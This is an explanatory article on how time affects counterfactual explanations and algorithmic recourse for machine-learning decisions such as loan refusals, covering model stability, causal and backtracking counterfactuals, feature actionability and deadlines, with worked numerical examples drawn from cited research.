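# Time in Counterfactual Explanations of Machine-Learning Decisions

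## Counterfactual explanations, recourse and the assumption that nothing changes

A counterfactual explanation states how the facts about a person would have had to differ for a machine-learning model to decide otherwise. A bank that refuses a loan might say, for instance, that it would have approved the application with an income of 60,000. Employers, hospitals and courts also use models for decisions about people. The person can use the explanation to understand part of why they were refused and to work out what to change before applying again. Making those changes takes time. A pay rise or a degree may come years after the refusal, and by then the applicant's other circumstances, the economy, the competing applicants and the model may also have changed. Counterfactual explanations became popular after 2017, and the paper that made their dependence on time its subject dates from 2020.

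The models being explained are mostly classifiers. A classifier takes a list of values describing a case, called its features, and returns a label such as "approve" or "refuse". Each possible case is a point in a space with one axis for each feature. The classifier divides this space into regions, and the decision boundary is the line or surface that separates refusals from approvals.

Suppose a bank uses a simple classifier that adds an applicant's income in thousands to ten times the number of years in the current job, and approves the loan if the total is at least 80. An applicant who earns 52,000 and has held the job for two years scores 52 + 20 = 72 and is refused. The applicant would have been approved with an income of 60,000 and the same time in the job, or with 2.8 years in the job and the same income.

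Nobody needs a special method to explain that rule, but most models are harder to read. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) deliberately built a small neural network for a demonstration, and it still had 941 adjustable weights. Counterfactual explanations are post-hoc, meaning that they leave the model unchanged and account for its output afterwards, from the outside.

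### The nearest approved point

Wachter and colleagues wrote about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and what a company could usefully tell people without disclosing its model. Their example was a loan applicant who earned £30,000 and would have received the loan at £45,000. Under their definition, the person's score would have been different if certain variables had taken other values "and all other variables had remained constant". They took the idea of the closest possible world from philosophy and used it to mean the smallest change to the person's data that produces the other outcome.

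Finding that change is a minimisation problem. In the compact notation of Ferrario and Loi (2020), in *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events*, it reads:

c* = arg min over c of [ L(h(c), y) + d(x, c) ]

Here x is the applicant's actual data, (52, 2) in the loan example, h is the model, and y is the outcome the applicant wants. A candidate c is a set of altered values, and h(c) is the model's output for it. The loss function L grows as h(c) gets further from y, and d(x, c) is the distance from x to c. The first term favors candidates across the decision boundary, and the second favors candidates close to x. The counterfactual point c* is the c that makes the whole sum smallest, which is what "arg min" means.

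In the original 2017 version, Wachter and colleagues used the squared gap between output and target as the loss, multiplied it by a weight λ, and raised λ step by step until the output was close enough to the target. If λ is too small, the search can settle on a point very near the applicant but still on the wrong side of the boundary.

The choice of distance function d matters a lot because money and years have no common unit. Wachter and colleagues suggested dividing each feature's change by that feature's median absolute deviation (roughly, how far a typical person in the data lies from the middle value) and adding up the results. A change in a feature that varies widely in the population then counts for less. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, objected that the exchange rate between features then depends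 arbitrarily on the data. A year in the job might equal 5,000 of income in one lender's records and 10,000 in another's.

In the loan example, the choice of rate changes the advice. If 5,000 of income counts as one year in the job, the missing 8,000 counts as 1.6 years, so the nearest point is the one with 0.8 more years in the job. At a rate of 10,000 the two options tie, and at 20,000 the bank would tell the applicant to earn more. None of these rates reflects how hard either change would be for this applicant or how long it would take.

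### Feasibility, actionability and sparsity

Without further constraints, the search can also suggest changes that nobody can make. When Wachter and colleagues applied it to a model that predicted law students' grades, the counterfactuals for black students involved a change of race. Such a result is informative about the model but useless as advice. Later papers therefore added requirements, three of which became more or less standard.

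Ferrario and Loi call a counterfactual explanation feasible if it respects the causal relations between the features. For example, a person can't get younger, or go from a high-school diploma to a master's degree without getting older. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, measured how often a search that ignores causal relations produces infeasible points. They generated sets of varied counterfactual points for a classifier that predicted income from census data. Nearly 80% of the points changed the person's education, and more than a third of those were infeasible, mostly because they added a degree without increasing the person's age. Their remedy was to filter out infeasible points after the search.

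An explanation is actionable if the particular person can reasonably carry it out. Ferrario and Loi note that earning another 10,000 a year may be easy for someone affluent and daunting for someone on a low income, though causally the change is the same. Requiring explanations to be actionable can make them harder to find. Asemota and Hooker, in *Using Longitudinal Data for Plausible Counterfactual Explanations*, ran Mothilal and colleagues' method on hospital records, with a model that predicted respiratory failure. When every feature could vary, about half of the explanations changed something immutable, such as the patient's religion. When only vital signs could vary, this no longer happened, but the method found explanations for only 120 of the 229 patients.

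Sparsity means that the explanation changes only a few features, which makes it easier to understand and perhaps to act on. The choice of distance partly determines how sparse the explanation is. In the loan example, suppose 5,000 of income counts as much as one year in the job. If distance is the sum of the separate changes, the nearest counterfactual changes only the time in the job, to 2.8 years. With straight-line distance, it changes both features, to an income of 53,600 and 2.64 years in the job.

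The terms still vary between papers. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) uses "feasible" for what a person can do, which is close to Ferrario and Loi's "actionable". It uses "plausible" for a point that looks like a realistic case.

### Acting in a world of causes

A counterfactual point gives target feature values for an applicant. Recourse is a person's ability to reverse an unfavourable decision by acting, and researchers also use the word for the action they recommend. In early methods, researchers assumed they could find this action by subtracting the applicant's present values from the counterfactual point and recommending the differences as changes to make. This works if the applicant can change each feature without affecting the others.

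Often a person cannot change one feature while keeping the others fixed. Barocas and colleagues illustrated this with income and length of employment, the two features in the loan example. Suppose the refused applicant takes a new job at 60,000. The income now matches the one in the explanation, but the years in the job have dropped to zero and the score has fallen from 72 to 60. If the applicant instead stays in the current job and gets a rise of 3,000 after six months, the score is 55 + 25 = 80, and the bank approves the loan at an income well below 60,000.

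Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, proposed handling such dependencies with a structural causal model, a set of equations that each give one variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. The noise term stands for everything else that determines the variable's value for this person. An action is treated as an intervention that sets or shifts a variable from outside, and the equations determine what happens to the variables downstream.

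Their small example concerns a different bank, which approves a loan if salary plus five times the account balance reaches 225,000. The applicant has a salary of 75,000 and a balance of 25,000, which makes 200,000. If the features moved independently, the applicant would need 25,000 more in salary or 5,000 more in the account. But people in this example save 30% of their salary, so the equation for the balance is

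balance = 0.3 × salary + noise

The person's actual data give a noise term of 25,000 − 22,500 = 2,500. We then intervene to set the salary to 85,000 and recompute everything that depends on it. The balance becomes 25,500 + 2,500 = 28,000 and the total becomes 85,000 + 140,000 = 225,000, so a salary rise of 10,000 is enough.

An intervention can also either override an equation or add to it. When a person borrows 5,000 from relatives and keeps saving as before, the loan adds to their balance, and Karimi and colleagues model that as an additive intervention.

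Ignoring causes makes the advice in the salary example more demanding than necessary, but in other cases it can make the advice fail. Karimi and colleagues prove that changing only the features that differ at the counterfactual point will in general lead to that point if and only if none of those features affects any other feature in the causal model. Otherwise the person ends up at a different point, which may be on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

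They also tried the method on German credit records. In one case, the classifier labelled a 32-year-old man risky when he applied for 1,938 in credit over 24 months. The nearest counterfactual point differed from him only in age, which was 38, so following it would mean waiting six years. The causal method recommended applying a year later for 800 less. Across 50 refused people, the advice that ignored causes required on average 39% more change than the causal advice with one type of classifier and 65% more with another. These percentages are at best a rough guide to anyone's actual effort, because they rely on linear equations fitted to the data and a formula that adds up changes relative to each feature's range.

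Leaving causes out is defensible when people use an explanation to understand or contest a decision, but much harder to defend when they use it as advice. Wachter and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that their method treats variables as independent. They argued that accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to a layperson, and that someone who only wants to check the data for mistakes does not need one. Karimi and colleagues, whose survey covers more than fifty technical papers, concede that nobody can establish the causal structure from observational records alone, and they found that the large majority of methods did not use it.

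Causal recourse does not account for time by itself either. Beretta and Cinquini (2023) observe in *The Importance of Time in Causal Algorithmic Recourse* that these models usually treat an effect as following its cause instantly. In the equations above, the extra 3,000 in savings arrives at the same moment as the pay rise.

### A model and a world that hold still

Whether the 32-year-old man waits one year or six, the advice is good only if the same classifier is still used to assess him at the end of the wait, and if the relations between his age, credit and repayment period have not changed. Together, these two conditions are called the stability assumption.

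The assumption that nothing changes covers both the model and the world. The formula for the counterfactual point contains a single model, h, with no date, and Wachter and colleagues held the network's weights fixed while they searched. A definition that Karimi and colleagues quote in their survey describes recourse as obtaining the desired outcome "from a fixed model". They also say in a footnote that what would have happened is a guide to what will happen only if the laws connecting the variables are stationary, meaning they do not change over time.

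A change in either the bank's decision rule or the applicant's other circumstances can be enough to make the assumption fail. Suppose the refused loan applicant keeps the job for another 0.8 years, a little under ten months, and reaches a score of 80. If the bank has meanwhile raised its threshold to 85, it refuses the loan again. If the threshold is still 80 but the employer has cut the salary to 50,000, the score is 78 and the bank also refuses.

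Early researchers knew about this problem. In 2017 Wachter and colleagues limited the use of counterfactuals as guidance to models and environments with "low variability over time", or to models "artificially frozen" for the individual. They also suggested that a company could bind itself by contract for a set period, which raises the question of whether an explanation is a promise. Mothilal and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the information helps a person get a better outcome "assuming that the algorithm remains relatively static", and then made a static model a formal premise. Relying on this premise, they measured validity as the share of generated points that the existing model classified as desired, which was nearly 100%. For someone who has to act first, validity has to mean the share of carried-out recommendations that lead to the favourable outcome, which a test against the existing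 model cannot measure.

Later in 2019, Barocas and colleagues listed the model's stability over time among the hidden assumptions behind counterfactual explanations and gave reasons to doubt it. Lenders routinely retrain credit models on newer data. They may do so because of a recession, or because many borrowers have changed their behaviour in response to the explanations they received.

All of these passages are brief. In 2020, Ferrario and Loi complained that nobody had specified what stability meant or how it related to the explanations, and they addressed both questions. They argued that the assumption of stability fails in most real applications because organisations retrain their models. A person can then make every change listed in the explanation and be refused again, which they called an "unfortunate counterfactual event".

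Their analysis distinguishes three times. At t₀ the person receives a decision and the accompanying advice. At t₁ the person has carried out the advice. At t₂, which may coincide with t₁ or come later, the model then in force makes a new decision. They discuss the delay between t₀ and t₁ and place the retraining within it. But a bank can also retrain its model between t₁ and t₂, so the time lag that matters to the applicant, τ, runs from t₀ to t₂. For the loan applicant who waits, t₁ comes nearly ten months after t₀, and t₂ comes whenever the new application goes in.

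To keep the argument simple, Ferrario and Loi suppose that the person's data at t₁ match the counterfactual point exactly. But they note that a date of birth never changes, education changes slowly, and the money in a card account changes all the time. An applicant who needs ten more months to reach 2.8 years in the job may have a different income by then.

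## What a counterfactual explanation says about the past and about the future

In the loan example, the bank refused an applicant who earned 52,000 and had two years in the job. It can explain the refusal by saying "Had your income been 60,000, we would have approved the loan", which is about the model in use that day. It can also make a recommendation, "If you raise your income to 60,000, we will approve the loan", which is about a later model and the applicant as they will be by then. One is easily mistaken for the other, and Ferrario and Loi count the recommendation as part of a counterfactual explanation. In their view, it distinguishes counterfactual explanations from purely descriptive ones, such as a list of how much each feature contributed to the score.

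The first sentence is easy to check. Anyone with a copy of the bank's rule can enter an income of 60 and two years in the job, get 60 + 20 = 80, and see that this reaches the threshold. The check requires no facts about the economy or the applicant's career, and it works whether or not the rule is sensible. Wachter and colleagues compare explaining a model's output with explaining why someone holds a belief, and their example is a person who trusts somebody for being a Capricorn. That person would have trusted a Leo less, even if star signs have nothing to do with honesty.

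### From "would have" to "will"

The recommendation follows from the explanation only with four further premises. Written out, the inference is:

1. With an income of 60,000 and two years in the job, the applicant would have got the loan on the day of the refusal.
2. The applicant can raise their income to 60,000.
3. Nothing else that affects the score changes before the next application.
4. The bank still calculates the score in the same way.
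5. The bank still approves applications at a score of 80.
6. **Thus:** the applicant can get the loan by raising their income to 60,000.

Suppose the applicant's employer pays at most 56,000 for this post and nobody else is hiring. Then premise 2 is false and the advice is useless. The conditional "if you raise your income to 60,000, we will approve the loan" may still be true, but the applicant cannot benefit from it. If one of premises 3 to 5 is false, however, the conditional itself can turn out false.

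Taken literally, premise 3 fails whenever any time passes, because the years in the job change. Usually the inference still works. If the applicant stays and gets the rise after six months, the score is 60 + 25 = 85, which is above the required 80. But changing employer resets the years in the job, and the applicant then needs two years at the new salary to reach 80. So the inference needs only a weaker premise, that the other changes do not cancel the gain. This is simple to check for a rule that adds two numbers, but harder for a neural network, where another year in the job might count for or against the applicant depending on the other inputs.

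Premise 4 fails if, for example, the bank has refitted its model to newer data and a year in the job now counts for six points instead of ten. The applicant who gets the rise after six months then scores 60 + 15 = 75, and the bank refuses again. Premise 5 can fail while premise 4 holds, because a bank can raise its threshold, to 90 for example, without changing the model.

In all of these cases the first sentence stays true, because later events cannot change the fact that 60,000 and two years would have given a score of 80 against a threshold of 80 on the day of the refusal. A recommendation can also be sound when the matching explanation is false. An income of 56,000 would not have been enough on the day of the refusal, because 56 + 20 = 76. But an applicant who gets a rise to 56,000 after six more months in the same job scores 56 + 25 = 81, and the bank approves.

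### Closest worlds and nearest points

Whether a counterfactual is true depends on unstated background facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) illustrates this with a puzzle that Nelson Goodman raised in 1947. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" seems true, but only because the match is dry and there is oxygen in the room. Adding the condition that the room had no oxygen makes the counterfactual false. Adding "and had you just changed jobs" to "Had your income been 60,000" does the same to the bank's explanation, and such conditions can arise unnoticed in the months between two applications.

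In a simplified version of the account most popular among philosophers, due mainly to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true when C holds in all the closest worlds where A holds. A world is a complete way that things could have been, and for Lewis its closeness is its similarity to the actual world. The closest worlds in which I strike a match have oxygen in the room, because the actual room has it. What counts as similar depends on the context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with W. V. Quine's example of Caesar in charge in the Korean War. One can say that he would have used the atom bomb if the conversation is about his brutality, or that he would have used catapults if it is about his weapons.

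Wachter and colleagues took the phrase "closest possible world" from this tradition, but they use the distance d(x, c) for a different purpose. Lewis used similarity to determine whether a counterfactual is true, whereas in the loan example the bank's rule determines that. An income of 60,000 with two years in the job would have been enough, and so would 52,000 with 2.8 years. Both explanations are true, and the distance only determines which one the bank gives. A badly chosen distance can therefore make an explanation unhelpful without making it false.

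Another difference is that Lewis compared whole worlds, including their histories, whereas d(x, c) compares two short lists of numbers that describe one person at one moment. Those lists contain no history except what a feature such as years in the job records.

### Would the past have been different too?

Suppose the applicant had earned 60,000 at the time of the application. Something earlier would probably have been different too, since people rarely get another 8,000 a year without a reason. Perhaps the applicant would have moved to a better-paying employer a year before. Then they would have had one year in the job and a score of 60 + 10 = 70, and the bank would still have refused. Philosophers use the term "backtracking" for this kind of reasoning, from a supposed fact to the different past that would have led to it.

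In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979), Lewis argued that we do not ordinarily read counterfactuals this way. Counterfactuals are vague, and some contexts invite backtracking. On the standard reading, though, the closest world has exactly our history until shortly before the supposed event. A "small miracle", a local violation of our laws of nature, then brings the event about. Lewis's ranking of worlds gives great weight to exact agreement over a long stretch of history and little or no weight to approximate resemblance in particular facts, which is what d(x, c) measures. On this reading, the applicant has the same two years in the job but suddenly has a higher salary, and the bank approves.

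Lewis wanted the ranking to explain why later events depend on earlier ones and not the other way round. Elga, in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, argues that it fails to do so in many ordinary cases because of how irreversible physical processes behave. The bank does not need to settle this dispute, because Wachter and colleagues' definition removes the ambiguity by holding all other variables constant. However, the definition then describes an applicant whose salary is different without any earlier change that would explain it.

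In a structural causal model, an intervention takes the place of the miracle, and the noise terms, which represent the background conditions, stay the same. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) gave the first general mathematical treatment of the alternative, backtracking, which keeps all the equations in force and lets the noise terms differ.

Judea Pearl's example of a firing squad illustrates the difference between intervening and backtracking. A court orders an execution, the captain signals, two riflemen shoot and the prisoner dies. Suppose the first rifleman had not shot. If we intervene on him alone, the captain still signals, the second rifleman shoots and the prisoner dies. If we backtrack, we infer that the captain gave no signal, so the second rifleman doesn't shoot either and the prisoner lives.

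When the variables are numbers, there are usually many ways to backtrack. The main example has three equations:

X = U_X

Y = X + U_Y

Z = X + Y + U_Z

The U's are noise terms. X could be a person's training, Y their pay and Z their savings, in arbitrary units. The observed values are X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, so the noise terms must be 1, 1 and −1. Suppose Y had been 3. An intervention leaves X at 1, so Z = 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. Backtracking keeps Y's equation, so X, U_Y or both must change for Y to reach 3. If the whole difference comes from U_Y, Z is again 3. If it all comes from X, then X is 2 and Z is 4. If half comes from each, X is 1.5 and Z is 3.5.

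To choose between these answers, von Kügelgen and colleagues need to specify how likely each alternative set of noise terms u* is, given the actual set u. One of their options is

P(u* | u) ∝ exp(−d(u*, u))

which makes sets closer to the actual one more likely. So there is a distance here as well, but it compares background conditions instead of features. If a change in U_X is as likely as a change in U_Y, the half-and-half answer comes out on top. If training is much less likely to have been different, the answer moves towards that of the intervention.

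They think interventions are right for recourse, as Karimi and colleagues do, but find backtracking more promising for understanding or contesting a decision. Backtracking can start from the approval and infer which features would most likely have led to it, which is close to what people want to know when they ask why they failed. They think Wachter and colleagues' method neither intervenes nor backtracks, because it holds the remaining features at their actual values whatever the causal relations. Wachter and colleagues saw it as closer to Pearl's interventions, which is partly right, since it changes a feature from outside as an intervention does, but it leaves out the effects of that change on other features.

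Backtracking counterfactuals make poor advice. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that if two causal models produce the same values from the same noise terms, they also have the same backtracking counterfactuals, even when their causal arrows point in opposite directions. For example, if pay and savings always go together, pay might determine savings, savings might determine pay, or a third factor might determine both. The backtracking claim that higher pay would have gone with higher savings is true in all three cases, but a pay rise will increase an applicant's savings only in the first.

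Readers may interpret an explanation either way. Von Kügelgen and colleagues cite psychological research from 2013 in which people backtracked more when asked about the causes of a counterfactual state, whereas most people asked about its effects did not backtrack. A refused applicant who wonders "how would I have come to earn 60,000?" may therefore picture a quite different person from the one in the bank's calculation.

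### What carries over into next year

Noise terms also matter when a counterfactual explanation is applied to the future. In the savings example of Karimi and colleagues, a salary of 85,000 was enough because the applicant's noise term stayed at 2,500 in the equation balance = 0.3 × salary + noise. Holding the term fixed is reasonable when asking what would have happened last year. If the rise comes next year, the calculation also assumes that whatever added the 2,500 to the account will do so again.

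Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2022), in *Counterfactuals for the Future*, call a counterfactual "forward-looking" when it is used to predict a later outcome, and they ask when this is legitimate. In one of their examples, a school has to decide which students get tutoring. Test results depend partly on things the school has not recorded, such as family income and encouragement from parents. The school can work out the combined effect of these things on each student's results this year and use the same figure for next year. Or it can draw a new figure for each student at random from the distribution for all students.

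The better choice depends on how stable the unrecorded factors are for each student and how much students differ in lasting ways. Bynum and colleagues model each year's noise as a lasting personal value, with variance σ_μ² across people, plus a new disturbance each year, with variance σ_U². Without the yearly disturbance, reusing this year's noise is exactly right. In simulations with 1,000 individuals, they found that reusing it also worked well when the lasting differences were large enough, even if the noise was unstable over time.

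That second finding is about groups. Their test was whether the predicted distribution of outcomes matched the true one, which is what a school needs if it wants to reduce inequality, but a loan applicant has only their own case to worry about. For a single person, it follows from the equations that the best estimate of next year's noise is this year's multiplied by

σ_μ² / (σ_μ² + σ_U²)

If the lasting and the fresh parts vary equally, this fraction is one half. Suppose that holds in the savings example and that the noise averages zero across customers. The estimated noise for next year is then 1,250, which makes the balance 26,750. The total is 85,000 + 133,750 = 218,750, short of the required 225,000. At this salary, the applicant would have got the loan last year but will probably not get it next year, even though the bank's rule and the savings equation are unchanged.

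This is a problem for any advice that rests on one individual's noise terms. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (De Toni, Teso and colleagues, 2024) defines recourse at a future moment t + τ and shows that such advice cannot be optimal unless the world is fully deterministic.

### Dates and versions

An explanation of a past decision needs a date because the bank will use several models over the years, and the explanation is about only one of them. Suppose the applicant asks for reasons six months after the refusal, when the bank has a new model that gives only six points for a year in the job. If the bank runs the old application through the new model, the score is 52 + 12 = 64, and the bank will report that an income of 68,000 would have been enough. That is wrong, because 60,000 would have been enough under the model that made the decision.

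Wachter and colleagues anticipated this and proposed that organisations either compute counterfactuals when they make a decision or archive a copy of the model to compute them later. Recording only the model's version number is probably not enough, since the threshold can change separately. The bank would also have to keep the applicant's data as it stood on the day of the decision, which matters to anyone who wants to show that the bank had their income wrong.

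A recommendation needs a date for a different reason, which is that it can lapse. Ferrario and Loi suggest that an organisation could give its counterfactual explanations an "expiration date" if it is confident that nothing exceptional will happen before then. Such a date makes sense for the recommendation, but the explanation does not need one because it will be as true in ten years as it is today.

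### One method or two?

Explanations and recommendations differ enough that there is a case for computing them separately. An explanation needs only the model and the person's data, while a recommendation also needs some idea of what the person can do, what the results would be and what the bank's rule will be by the time the person has acted. The two tasks also require different features. A search restricted to features that students can change would have given Wachter and colleagues' law students better advice, but it would have hidden the model's dependence on race.

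They may need different distances as well. Asemota and Hooker regard counterfactual points as possible future states of a person. They therefore measure how far a proposed change is from the most similar changes that people in the data actually went through:

L = average of ‖(e − x) − Dᵢ‖ over the s closest observed changes Dᵢ

Here x is the person's present data and e is the counterfactual point. When this was applied to hospital records and every feature was allowed to vary, 74% of the points from a standard search involved a feature with no observed changes. The records covered only four hours, so some of those features may well change over a longer period. A doctor looking for a treatment has good reason to set such points aside, but someone auditing the model does not, because the points still show what its prediction depends on.

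One reason to keep the two together is that a refused applicant wants the loan, and will treat "had your income been 60,000" as a target whatever the bank calls it. This is reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments by the psychologist Ruth Byrne in which people who thought through how an event could have gone differently, in order to make plans, did better in similar situations afterwards. If little time passes, one sentence can both explain the refusal and guide the next application. Wachter and colleagues mention an applicant who is about to get a pay rise and wants to know whether it is worth reapplying. And if every explanation had to come with a causal model and a forecast, the expense might lead many organisations to provide neither.

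These are good reasons to give people both pieces of information at once, but weaker reasons to get both from the same search, unless the delay is short and the features do not affect one another. The bank in the loan example could write: "We refused your application of 5 January under version 3 of our model. You scored 72, and with an income of 60,000 you would have scored the 80 you needed. If you stay in your job at your present salary, you will reach 80 in late October, and we will approve a new application then if we have not changed the model or the threshold."

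## Which features a person can change, and by when

Advice to stay in the same job until late October is useful partly because it includes a date. Recourse researchers usually divide features into actionable and non-actionable ones without giving a date. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) treats education as something a borrower can raise. Many people can do that in three years, but someone who needs a loan by the summer can't. *FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) gives an example of infeasible advice in which a job applicant is told to get a degree within two months. The same advice could be reasonable if the applicant had three years.

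A claim that a feature is "actionable" is incomplete without a time period. De Toni and colleagues write that actionability "inherently includes considerations of timing", and they point out that when a change starts matters as well as how long it takes. A degree taken late in life, for example, may be a heavier financial burden and raise the person's salary by less than one taken earlier.

### How features behave over time

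The table sorts features by what can happen to them as the months pass.

| Behaviour | Example | What six months can do |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Birthplace | Nothing |
| Changes only with the calendar | Age | Adds six months, whatever the person does |
| Changes if the person waits | Months since a missed payment | Adds six, unless the person misses another payment |
| Changes quickly | Loan amount requested | Allows any change, even on the first day |
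| Changes slowly | Education | Allows a short course but not a degree |
| Irreversible | Having ever defaulted | Can turn "no" into "yes", never the reverse |
| Records a history that new entries dilute | Share of payments made on time | Moves it a little, and less if the record is long |

Some features belong in two rows. A degree takes years to get and is then permanent. Years in the current job increase while the person waits, but reset to zero if the person changes employers.

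A share calculated over a person's whole history can change very slowly, because new records only dilute the old ones. Suppose a borrower has made 21 of 24 monthly payments on time, which is 87.5%. If the next n payments are all on time, the share becomes (21 + n) / (24 + n). It reaches 90% after 6 months and 95% after 36, but it never reaches 100%. A borrower with the same 87.5% over 240 months needs 60 months of on-time payments to reach 90%.

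Researchers disagree most about the features that change quickly. Ustun and colleagues let applicants in a set of German credit records change the amount and length of the loan, and one person's listed changes include asking for 3,684 instead of 7,432. *Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) uses the same records but treats both features as unchangeable. In a simulation modelled on these records, Beretta and Cinquini make the length of the loan mutable but not actionable, because it changes only when something else does, such as the amount. An applicant can ask for half the money within minutes, but that may not be enough to buy the car they want the loan for, so no single setting is right for everyone.

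The lender also partly controls which row a feature belongs in. Using data on 30,000 credit card customers, Ustun and colleagues found that certain people had no route to approval under some of their models, and traced this to a feature recording whether the person had ever defaulted. They suggest replacing it with one that records whether the person has defaulted recently. If "recently" means within 36 months, a person barred by a past default would wait at most 36 months instead of being barred permanently.

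### Waiting as an action

In the loan example, the applicant can get approval by waiting 0.8 years, if the bank has not changed its rule. Standard methods have no room for this, because in them "doing nothing" means adding zero to every feature. In reality, doing nothing for τ years still adds τ to the time in the job. If the applicant's pay also rises steadily by g thousand a year, the score after τ years is 72 + (10 + g)τ, and it reaches 80 when

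τ = 8 / (10 + g)

The applicant would qualify in 0.8 years with no pay rise, and in a little over seven months if pay rises at a rate of 3,000 a year. To qualify within six months, the applicant needs pay to rise at a rate of 6,000 a year.

Whether "wait" counts as recourse depends on what the waiting involves. Ustun and colleagues value recourse as a form of human agency. Waiting for a birthday doesn't fit that idea, because nothing the person does makes any difference. But a borrower who needs a missed payment to be further in the past has to pay every bill in the meantime. Staying in a job also takes effort, and may mean turning down a better-paid one. It seems fair to call these recourse. Telling people that only a birthday will help is still useful, because they can plan around it and avoid wasting effort on other changes. A lender checking its model should still count such cases separately,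 because those applicants can't influence the outcome.

Waiting is also useless when a person will not get another decision in time. *Responsiveness Verification* (Cheon, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) describes a risk score developed by Pennsylvania's sentencing commission that predicts that every male defendant under 21 will reoffend, whatever his criminal history. A 19-year-old will leave that group in two years, but that does not help him if a court uses the score this month.

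A distance function that counts only the 0.8-year wait treats applicants alike even when the delay harms one much more than another. Suppose an applicant needs 10,000 now for urgent repairs, and the bank charges 8% a year while another lender charges 20%. Borrowing from the other lender for 0.8 years and then switching to the bank costs an extra 10,000 × 0.12 × 0.8 = 960 in interest. If nobody else will lend, the applicant has to go without the repairs. If the repairs are to a car the applicant drives to work, they could lose their job, which would reset their years in the job to zero. The same wait would do almost no harm to an applicant who wants to build an extension next year.

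### Writing the limits into the search

Ustun and colleagues describe what a person can do with an action set, written A(x), which contains every change available to someone whose present data are x. They then look for the cheapest action a that satisfies two conditions:

minimise cost(a; x) such that f(x + a) = approve and a ∈ A(x)

A feature is immutable if A(x), the set of changes available to a person with features x, allows no change to it. Some features are immutable only for certain people. For example, having a PhD is immutable only for people who already have one. Ustun and colleagues search for actions with an integer-programming solver, a program that searches over discrete choices. It either returns the easiest action that would change the model's decision or proves that none exists, and in their experiments this took less than a tenth of a second. The proof is useful because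 an ordinary search can miss an action that exists.

Whether a person has recourse depends heavily on how far each feature may move. Ustun and colleagues show that if features have no upper or lower bounds, a linear classifier with a single actionable feature gives everyone recourse, because a large enough change in that feature, such as income, can outweigh all the others. They recommend loose bounds, and accept that some people may then have recourse only through drastic changes, such as raising their income from $50,000 to $1 million. A deadline gives a less arbitrary bound. If an applicant's pay can rise by at most 3,000 a year, it can rise by at most 1,500 in six months.

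Other constraints deal with direction and with links between features. A one-way constraint, such as "education cannot fall", requires the change in that feature to be zero or more. In a linked constraint, one change forces another. Kothari and colleagues give the example of an account history that grows by two years, which must make the customer two years older. Markou and colleagues link education to age in the same spirit:

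education′ > education ⇒ age′ > age

A constraint can require that a person who gains a degree also gets older, so that age′, the age at the counterfactual point, is greater than the present age. This rules out a degree that takes no time, but any increase in age satisfies it, so a master's degree after one day would pass if the data recorded age in days. A better constraint would require age′ to be at least the present age plus the length of the course.

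Once every slow feature has such a link to age, adding the constraint age′ − age ≤ T sets a deadline, where T is the time allowed in years. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) includes an example in which the customer's age may rise by 0 to 100 years when their account history gets longer. Replacing 100 with 0.5 would set a six-month deadline, provided that the data record age in steps of six months or less. A model that does not use age would need a separate variable for elapsed time.

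When someone has to buy a house and move in within two months of applying for the loan, Beretta and Cinquini propose imposing that deadline on the search, which then looks for the least demanding action whose effects arrive in time. They add that the time needed may depend on the person. For example, how long it takes to get fit through diet and exercise depends on age and current weight.

### Reachable sets

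Kothari and colleagues approach the problem from the other end. They first list every point that a person can get to, which they call the reachable set:

R(x) = { x + a : a ∈ A(x) }

Then they run the model on each point in the list. If it approves any of them, the person has recourse. If it approves none and the list is complete, the person has no recourse, and they call the refusal a fixed prediction. Since the list doesn't depend on the model, a lender can draw it up once and use it to compare several models.

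The list has no deadline, but one is easy to add. Let R_T(x) be the set of feature values that a person with features x can reach within T months. Suppose a second lender gives 2 points for a loan of 10,000 or less, 3 points if the last missed payment was at least 24 months ago, and 3 points for a degree. It approves anyone with at least 5 points. An applicant without a degree asks for 15,000 and last missed a payment four months ago. A degree would take 36 months.

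| Months from now | Loan requested | Months since missed payment | Degree | Points | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15,000 | 4 | No | 0 | Refusal |
| 6 | 10,000 | 10 | No | 2 | Refusal |
| 20 | 10,000 | 24 | No | 5 | Approval |
| 36 | 15,000 | 40 | Yes | 6 | Approval |

Whether the applicant has recourse depends on the deadline. Within six months, the applicant can get 2 points at most, so R₆(x) contains no approved point and there is no recourse. R₃₆(x) contains several approved points. If the applicant misses no more payments, the smaller loan becomes available after 20 months and the full one after 36.

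A longer deadline never removes a point from the set, because anything the applicant can reach within 6 months is also within reach in 36. But a change that would lead to approval now may not do so later. In a made-up example from Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, a model approves people under 60 who have savings of at least 60,000, and refuses everyone aged 60 or over. A 58-year-old with little saved has two years to reach 60,000, after which the model will refuse them regardless of their savings. In another of their examples, the model approves a person with two loans or none, but refuses the same person with three loans or one. Someone paying off three loans one by one would have to apply while they had two left or after paying off all three.

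Kothari and colleagues looked for fixed predictions in real credit data. Their main dataset, HELOC, comes from a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO and covers home equity lines of credit, which are loans secured on a house. They used records of 5,842 people and trained three kinds of model. No available action could reverse the decision for 22.2% of the people refused by logistic regression, 22.3% of those refused by XGBoost and 31.3% of those refused by a random forest (the last two both combine many decision trees). The three models were about equally accurate, so a lender could have left fewer people without recourse, with almost no loss of accuracy, by avoiding the random forest. On another credit dataset, however, the random forest left only 0.2% without an action and the other two about 16%, so avoiding random forests is not a general rule.

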